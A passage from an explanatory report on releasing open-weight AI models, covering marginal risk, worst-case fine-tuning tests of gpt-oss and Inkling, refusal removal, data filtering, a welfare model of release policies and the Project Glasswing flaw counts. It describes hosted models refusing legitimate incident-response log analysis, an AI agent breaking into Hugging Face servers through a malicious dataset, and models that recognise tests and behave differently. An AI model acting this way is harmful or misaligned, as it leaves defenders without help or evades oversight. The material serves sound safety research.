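Outsiders also have to trust a finding they can't inspect. Independent confirmation helps. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. However, the NSA had briefed his agency. The companies say they told the government "promptly", but they withheld the dates, so outsiders can't check this.

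Affected parties are easiest to notify when there are few of them, as with HAWK's small team of designers. A weakness in common cryptography affects nearly everyone who uses the internet, so the developer has to choose whom to tell first. In December, it told the US government first. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so a private warning could help it attack foreign systems as well as prompt it to improve its defences. Foreign governments therefore have an interest in the developer also notifying someone outside the US government.

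Cryptographers have started to build such a body. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that they created the Cryptography Incident Review Group in November. Its 21 members plan to advise on responsible disclosure, communicating with affected parties and making systems more resilient, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. They can offer expertise that doesn't depend on one company or government, but a laboratory can ignore their advice.

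Laboratories can also share findings with each other before publishing. If two of them have the same result, they learn that a third may soon have it too. They can agree on a publication date, which reduces the danger that the laboratory most inclined to publish decides for all of them (the unilateralist's curse). Sharing works best for warnings and safety techniques, because sharing methods that make models more capable would tighten the race that worried Bostrom. It also has to include Chinese developers to help much with rediscovery, and competition authorities will probably question rivals that privately agree on what to keep from everyone else.

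## How much danger a release adds

Publishing a model that can help criminals may add very little danger if criminals can already download one just as good. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), experts broadly agreed that anyone judging the risks of openness should look at this added danger, called marginal risk. They agreed much less about what to compare a new model with or how to measure the difference.

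### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They based it on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. The table lists their six steps and summarises their answers for one kind of misuse: using a model to find flaws in other people's software.

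| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search software for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers have long had automated tools for this, some of them free |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Several layers of security, defenders who run the same tools first, and rewards for people who report flaws |
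| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one; closed models could help too, and their hosts would struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders respond to what is new? | Yes, by using models to test their own code and watch for attacks |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make these answers wrong? | Defenders might lose their better access to tools or fail to invest in them, or stronger models might favour attackers |

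Kapoor and colleagues reasonably concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low, but the assumptions behind that conclusion are now outdated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Publishing a fix is normally part of the defence, but here it helped the attacker find the flaw. Anyone repeating the six steps today would need to reassess both the evidence and the defences. They might still find that the next open model adds little, because GLM-5.3 is now part of the existing risk.

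When Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, the result was much worse. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open image models added to the risk because people could adapt them to depict a particular person, share the adapted models with others who had no technical skill, and run them on ordinary laptops and phones. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and saw no easy defence, although these models were far less capable than the ones that worry governments.

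Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. One mistake was to measure what a model could do but not what people could do without it. In 2023, for example, MIT researchers found that open models could supply information useful for making a pandemic virus and recommended preventing the spread of such models' weights, but they had not compared the models with an internet search. Kapoor and colleagues note that RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI did make that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better.

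Those results are now old, and a finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models tested and the time of the test. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as potentially able to give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

### Small increases can compound

Bengio and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which Tse and colleagues share: acceptable increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

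Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies publish models one after another, and each release raises the expected harm from some kind of misuse by 3%. Every company can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after all ten releases the expected harm is about 34% higher than at the start (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). After 24 such releases, it has doubled.

Marginal risk is measured against what people can already do, and each published model raises that baseline for the next company. The risk won't rise by the same amount each time, because a model similar to an earlier one may add almost nothing and better defences can cancel some of the increase. But if each model is slightly better than the last, companies that consider only marginal risk could approve every release on the way to a very dangerous one.

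A developer can partly avoid this by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, and by setting a limit on danger that applies regardless of what its rivals have done. When OpenAI's researchers tested the company's open models in 2025, they recommended considering absolute risk for the same reason.

Supporters of release reply that withholding a model cannot undo what rivals have already published. If one of the ten companies in the illustration withholds its model and the others release theirs, the total increase falls only from 34% to about 30%, and the public loses any benefit the withheld model would have brought. Kapoor and colleagues note, for example, that people will go on misusing the image models already on their computers to make fake images, even if every future model has excellent safeguards.

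This reply is convincing when people can already download an equally dangerous model. It is much weaker when a developer only expects a rival to publish one, since all ten companies could use the same excuse. Compounding is therefore a better argument for limits that bind every developer than for restraint by one company whose model is about as dangerous as its rivals'. A company whose model would be the most dangerous one available is in a different position, because its release would raise the baseline for everyone else.

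### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that a determined attacker would modify the model before using it. So before the release they ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, training gpt-oss-120b further to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it.

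They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made a version that almost never refused requests. They then used OpenAI's best internal training methods to make versions that were as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

The researchers compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

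| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
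| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

The extra training made the model much better on many of the biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

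Training barely improved the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly or giving up on promising ideas, and had little to do with security knowledge.

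Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability but did not significantly advance what the best models could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the model's abilities in biology and hacking had not reached High, the level below Critical on OpenAI's scale.

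OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so comparing gpt-oss with o3 helped show whether gpt-oss was too dangerous in absolute terms. Only the comparison with open models showed how much the release would add for someone who wanted a model that nobody could monitor. It would add a little, most clearly in troubleshooting real laboratory work, where a novice might most need help.

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage. They may also have understated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because they used small training sets and fairly simple tools. Still, the test provided much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, and OpenAI published enough of that evidence for outsiders to challenge it.

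### The tests of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines cited OpenAI's study when describing its tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Since neither was among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether they would add "material incremental risk" beyond the risk open models already posed. It also considered whether they might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for instance because Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text.

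The company's internal tests covered the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and their ability to use it. They also covered ordinary harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with harmless prompts that looked similar, in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open models.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable people, including children and users at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested how much the model helped with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found Inkling meaningfully more dangerous than existing open models or, where they assessed safeguards, found its safeguards meaningfully weaker.

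Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. The altered versions remained comparable to existing open models.

The range of tests was impressive, and using outsiders made it harder for the company to overlook inconvenient results. But its announcement included neither scores nor the names of the open models used for comparison, so readers cannot tell how close the result was. The fine-tuning, as the company described it, was also less demanding than OpenAI's. The company trained its model to comply, which reveals what the model already knows, while OpenAI also tried to teach its model new dangerous skills, as a well-funded attacker might.

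These gaps matter less when several stronger models are already available, because releasing a weaker one probably adds little risk even if the tests missed something. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer whose model leads the field, and Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models give some idea of what open models may soon be able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

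AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model from the previous year. AISI had fewer simulations than short tasks, so it gives this result less weight.

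Price also affects how much danger a model adds, since a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. At advertised prices, one full-length run of the simulation cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI did not try hard to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models with unusually large advances in April. AISI tested only hacking. Epoch AI found a similar average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026, but neither figure measures how far open models trail in biology.

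Later in July, AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a new open model, on the same simulation in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In the institutes' earlier tests, only closed models had completed it. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be much harder for K3 to attack.

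How much danger K3 added therefore depends on which models it is compared with. It added no new ability beyond that of the best closed models, but it completed six more steps of a serious attack than the open models people could download the day before, and it occasionally completed the whole attack.

For most criminals, the open baseline is more realistic. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public cannot use them that way. OpenAI's use of an unrestricted o3 had the same weakness, because it assumed attackers might already have access to everything a closed model could do. That assumption becomes less reasonable as closed models' safeguards improve.

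Commey distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute, which may be much shorter or longer. A lag of four to seven months therefore doesn't mean that withholding a model keeps the public safe for that long.

### Why refusals are a weak safeguard

Training a model to refuse adjusts the same weights that hold its other abilities, and someone who has those weights can adjust them again. Refusal training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so removing the refusals need not make the model less capable. When OpenAI's researchers removed them from gpt-oss, its refusal rate fell almost to zero while its scores on general tests held up.

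Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive this treatment. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo the existing techniques. Safeguards can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of the strongest known protections. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could weaken the model's safeguards in the same way.

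Refusals may still prevent some casual misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. Most people use whatever version an app gives them, and a teenager acting on impulse may give up after a refusal. But the effect is limited. Wallace and colleagues found that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so users of those models don't have to remove the refusals themselves.

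Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers met little resistance from GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that refusals reduce the danger only slightly, if at all.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

The data filtering that interests Thinking Machines is a more durable approach. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on a full set of web pages and scientific text, and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

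To find those documents, the researchers made a list of suspicious terms and flagged any text that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. A less strict filter ran some of the flagged texts through a small language model to identify the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

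The filtered models had learned far less about the removed subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, they scored no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. To restore the missing knowledge, the researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best existing techniques. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, because the models had learned little of it in the first place.

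O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the comparatively harmless dataset and tests that O'Brien's team used. The difficulty of producing such material would stop most individuals, but not a state with its own weapons scientists.

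The method failed in other ways:

- **Supplied information.** A second safeguard stopped the filtered models from using a passage of dangerous information that someone gave them, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both trained them further and supplied the passage.
- **Harmful behaviour.** Other researchers had removed abusive and toxic text from training data, with much less success. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, and not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime.
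- **False information.** The researchers also tried teaching models wrong facts about biological threats. This did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests of dangerous knowledge.

The first failure may be less serious than it looks. If an attacker can find the right passage with a search engine, the model adds only a convenient explanation of it. That explanation could still help a lot if the attacker is a novice who has found many papers but can't understand them.

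OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in that way. One likely explanation is that a model can still learn most of what is in a large collection from half of it, so a filter has to remove nearly everything on a subject to make much difference.

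Nobody has published a comparable result for a model close to the size of K3, which is about 400 times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model might infer some of the facts filtered out of its training data. Filtering is also less promising against hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer and describes research on safety tools designed for these models as limited.

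### What tests cannot show

Most developers of open models have not run tests as thorough as OpenAI's. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 for four evaluation practices that they consider suited to the particular risks of open weights. They found all four for only one family, and none for most. The developers of the other models released them without much evidence of whether they were dangerous. Tse and colleagues also find that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what was available before.

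Even a careful test can miss a danger. A model that fails a task might succeed with better tools, more attempts or a kind of training that nobody tried. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic admitted that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes both statements. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently afterwards.

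Test scores also leave out much of what an attacker has to do. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins, but someone trying to grow a virus also has to get the materials, work in a laboratory and avoid getting caught. A model could answer every question well and give an attacker little help, or do poorly overall and still solve the one problem that was holding a group back.

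Who the attacker is therefore changes what a score means. Zhang argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing every imagined attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as virology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

OpenAI's hacking results show why such details matter. Wallace and colleagues estimated, from how much repeated attempts helped, that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A patient group could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts inside a bank's network would probably alert the bank.

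OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert skills in machine learning. Such an attacker matters even though OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, because novices can download a model that an expert has altered.

Zhang wants developers to describe their imagined attackers before running the tests, much as medical researchers register the plan for a drug trial before they see the results. Otherwise a company that wants to publish could wait for the results and then choose an attacker its model doesn't help. But even a full description of the attacker wouldn't settle how much added danger is acceptable, a question Zhang leaves open. The six steps don't settle it either, since Kapoor and colleagues provide no way to weigh the danger of a release against its benefits, or against the downsides of withholding it.

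## Whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders

Withholding a dangerous AI model protects people only if it delays attackers, and it does harm if it delays defenders. A foreign intelligence service that can't download a model may be able to steal it, while a small hospital has no way to get it. Commey weighs these delays with a welfare model, a set of equations that compares release policies by their overall effect on society. Commey chose the numbers in the equations to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data.

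### Four policies and three groups

A laboratory in Commey's scenario has already trained an AI model that can help with both attack and defence. It must choose one of four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the laboratory offers only hosted or gated use.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory publishes the weights after a period τ (tau).
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with refusals and other default safeguards.
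- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes them immediately with hardly any safeguards.

Whether a laboratory withholds a model affects three groups. Skilled attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for other means if the laboratory denies them access. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many scattered software maintainers, companies and public bodies.

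For the first and last groups, the most important factor is how long they need to find an adequate substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, build their own model or download a rival's. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. GLM-5.3, whose weights became public 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was a good substitute for that model at reproducing known flaws but a poor one at building exploits.

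Commey gives each group a constant rate of success, λ (lambda), which makes its average wait 1/λ years. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers (λ_S), an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 a year for defenders (λ_D), an average wait of about 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up, so with two routes that each take two years on average, the average wait for the first success is one year.

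### Who has the capability for longer

Under restriction, a group can expect to have a substitute for a total time of

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

where ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which makes later time count for less. Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. With these numbers, skilled attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months. Since A always increases with λ, restriction gives skilled attackers more access time than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

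The attackers' advantage may be smaller in practice because Commey treats the two groups' searches for a substitute as independent. The easiest substitute is often another company's open model, which both groups can download on the same day. If such a model appears after six months on average, including it in both groups' rates of finding a substitute cuts the attackers' advantage from two months to about nine days. The advantage would stay larger if defenders lacked the hardware or staff to run the model.

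### Why faster attackers don't settle the matter

Commey also calculates how much capability a release adds for each group by a chosen date. If the AI model is worth q units of capability to a group, release adds q × e^(−λt), because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute after t years. In the table, t is one year and q is 1 for every group.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that release adds |
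|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Close to 1.00 |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but it helps opportunists most, since they could not otherwise get the capability. A laboratory therefore can't justify release just by showing that spies would get the capability anyway. It also has to weigh the protection defenders would provide against the harm skilled attackers and opportunists would do, plus any lasting loss from being unable to recall the weights.

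Different numbers can also reverse the order of the first two groups. If attackers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months, release adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers. If a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, attackers can gain more from its release even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do.

### The welfare formula

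To compare whole policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The integral runs from the decision into the indefinite future. Two further equations give the harm:

H(t) = E[h(Δ(t))] + m

Δ(t) = Δ₀ + q_S X_S(t) − (q_D + ηn) X_D(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Society's welfare under a policy | Calculated |
| t | Years since the decision | Varies |
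| ρ | Discount rate | 0.35 a year |
| b | Broad benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control | From 0.08 (controlled) to 0.40 (minimally restricted) |
| H | Expected harm at a given time | Calculated |
| I | One-off expected loss because nobody can recall the weights | 0 (controlled), 0.38 (safeguarded), 0.52 (minimally restricted) |
| E | Average over all the possible waiting times | Calculated |
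| h | Function that turns the attackers' lead into harm, which rises faster as the lead grows | Curve chosen by Commey |
| Δ | Attackers' lead over defenders | Calculated |
| Δ₀ | Their lead at the start | 0.05 |
| q_S, q_D | Capability the AI model gives skilled attackers and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| X_S, X_D | 1 once the group has the capability, 0 until then | Depends on the policy |
| n | How widely defenders take part | 0.18 (controlled), 0.48 (window), 1.00 (open) |
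| η | Extra protection from wide participation | 0.55 |
| m | Harm from opportunistic misuse | 0.02 (controlled), 0.24 (safeguarded), 0.62 (minimally restricted) |

If skilled attackers and defenders both have the capability, attackers lead by 0.05 + 1.10 − (0.95 + 0.55 × 0.18), or about 0.10, under controlled access. Under safeguarded open weights, defenders lead by about 0.16, even though Commey assumes that safeguards make them 13% less effective. This improvement for defenders depends on η, the benefit of having many defenders. If η were zero, attackers would lead by 0.20 under controlled access and by 0.32 under safeguarded open weights.

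Whether open weights favour defence depends largely on how much thousands of extra users would contribute. Commey points out that an attacker needs only one weak component while a defender has to secure them all, and that producing attacks often takes less work than checking every repair. But Commey also notes that maintainers know things about their own software that a central team can't easily learn.

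Commey compares this with cheap drones in Ukraine, which helped a smaller army resist a larger one. That advantage shrank once both sides had drones, and cheap attacks began to force expensive countermeasures. An early advantage for defenders from open weights could shrink in the same way, especially since weights are much easier to copy than drones.

Two of the assumptions are especially doubtful. In the formula for the attackers' lead, defenders under controlled access do not improve until they find a substitute. Programmes such as Anthropic's give approved defenders a strong model from the first day, so Commey's formula probably makes controlled access look worse than it is. The discount rate also makes release look better. At 35% a year, harm ten years from now counts for only 3% of its full value, although published weights will still be available. Only I, the one-off loss, can offset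 this, and the analyst has to choose its size.

### A test for release

In a simpler version of the mathematical model, harm rises in proportion to capability. As skilled attackers get faster, control delays them less, so the case for control weakens. Release becomes the better policy, if it ever does, when the attackers' rate passes ρθ/(1 − θ). θ (theta) is the net loss from release if skilled attackers had no other route, divided by all the harm they could do with the AI model.

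If θ is 0.5, release is better when attackers need less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, that threshold falls to about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, control is better no matter how quickly attackers find a substitute.

θ is below 1 only if release would be worthwhile even when skilled attackers already have the capability. A laboratory can test this by assuming that they do and asking whether the benefits to everyone else would exceed the opportunistic misuse and the lasting losses. If they would not, the possibility that foreign spies will get the capability anyway is not a good reason to publish. If they would, the laboratory still has to ask how quickly those spies would get a substitute.

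### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a head start, but they gain nothing exclusive from it unless they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. Commey gives the probability that they manage this as

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders beat the attackers if they have unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that one side or the other finishes within the window.

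Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders take about five months on average. The table applies the formula to those values and to two less favourable cases.

| Window | Commey's values | Attackers need five months on average | Defenders need a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Three months | 42% | 36% | 20% |
| One year | 70% | 51% | 44% |

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A window that short nearly always closes before defenders finish, so the attackers' speed hardly matters. Lengthening the window helps much less after the first year. With Commey's values, defenders would succeed only 72% of the time even if the window never closed, because attackers sometimes finish first.

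Figures on software patching offer a rough check on μ. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a study by the credit rating company Moody's, in which organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days to patch others. A μ of 2.5 implies a median of 101 days, so it is realistic for installing an existing patch. But Glasswing's partners also had to find the flaws, confirm them and write the patches, so the whole job probably takes longer. The study's data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and patching speeds may have changed since.

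Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. The security company Rapid7 found that most exploitation begins within days of a flaw becoming public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the same research, the average for the most serious flaws was three days (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Still, anyone who takes three months to install an important patch is exposed for most of that time. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, so attackers seem to reach this speed mostly without it.

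### Which policy comes out best

With Commey's illustrative values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years gives the highest welfare, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because the calculation only covered windows of up to two years.

Commey then varied 13 of the inputs at once, choosing 2,048 combinations spread across a range for each input, and recorded which policy came out best in each combination. A second set of 2,048 combinations used wider ranges.

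| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges, as Commey emphasises, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. In a third set with narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the combinations, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ones. Many of the window's wins were also by very small margins.

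The amount of opportunistic misuse and the size of the broad benefits from openness both mattered more than the speed of skilled attackers. In the main set, controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' speed to 12.9% in the fastest. By this measure, both sides in the public debate should spend more time estimating misuse and benefits, since they already talk a great deal about what China or criminal gangs will soon have.

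The results are also biased towards safeguarded open weights. Every combination in the main set assumes that default safeguards stop at least 30% of opportunistic misuse, and the illustrative value is 62%. That looks optimistic, because people can download "uncensored" versions of many open models. Commey assumes that open weights bring greater broad benefits than controlled access, except at the edge of the wider ranges, where the benefits all become equal.

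Commey also tested what happens if people need time to start using published weights. With the other inputs at their illustrative values, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders could use the weights sooner than skilled attackers could. Nobody has measured either delay, how long each group needs to find a substitute, how much harm opportunists would do, or how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work. The Hugging Face break-in and Project Glasswing provide some evidence about the defenders' side.

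### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 began with a malicious dataset that let an AI agent run its own code on one of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Another AI system that the company used to sort security alerts helped detect the break-in.

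Fortune (2026) identifies the hosted models that refused much of the log analysis as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team used AI agents running on GLM 5.2 instead, and Hugging Face estimates that the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

The safeguards on hosted models therefore delayed a defender during a real emergency. The delay was short because Hugging Face could switch to GLM 5.2, whose weights Z.AI had published the month before. Without a capable open model, the team would have had to persuade a provider to lift its refusals or do much of the work by hand.

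GLM 5.2 was good enough for the job, so the case is a stronger argument for having some good open models than for publishing the next, more dangerous one. The case provides no evidence about how fast skilled attackers find substitutes, because the intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI research model, which was available without a public release. Hugging Face said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organisations to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

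Another remedy is to loosen the safeguards for people the provider has identified. Commey suggests an emergency mode for known investigators, with records that nobody can secretly alter and a review afterwards. Anthropic's Defense tier now covers incident response. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that, in a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic's public model refused the first request every time. Safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts at the Defense tier and none at the Red Team tier. These results don't show how often a genuine investigator would still be refused. Approval takes days at best, so an organisation has to apply before it is attacked.

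Approved users can also lose access. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the US government to reverse its June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

### How many flaws Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a long head start. As part of the project, Anthropic searches for flaws in open-source software and keeps a public record of that search. The table shows the counts Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, almost seven months after the project began.

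| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Even that figure overstates the protection, because users may not have installed the fixes.

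Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a much lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, and that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The figure of 629 is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post.

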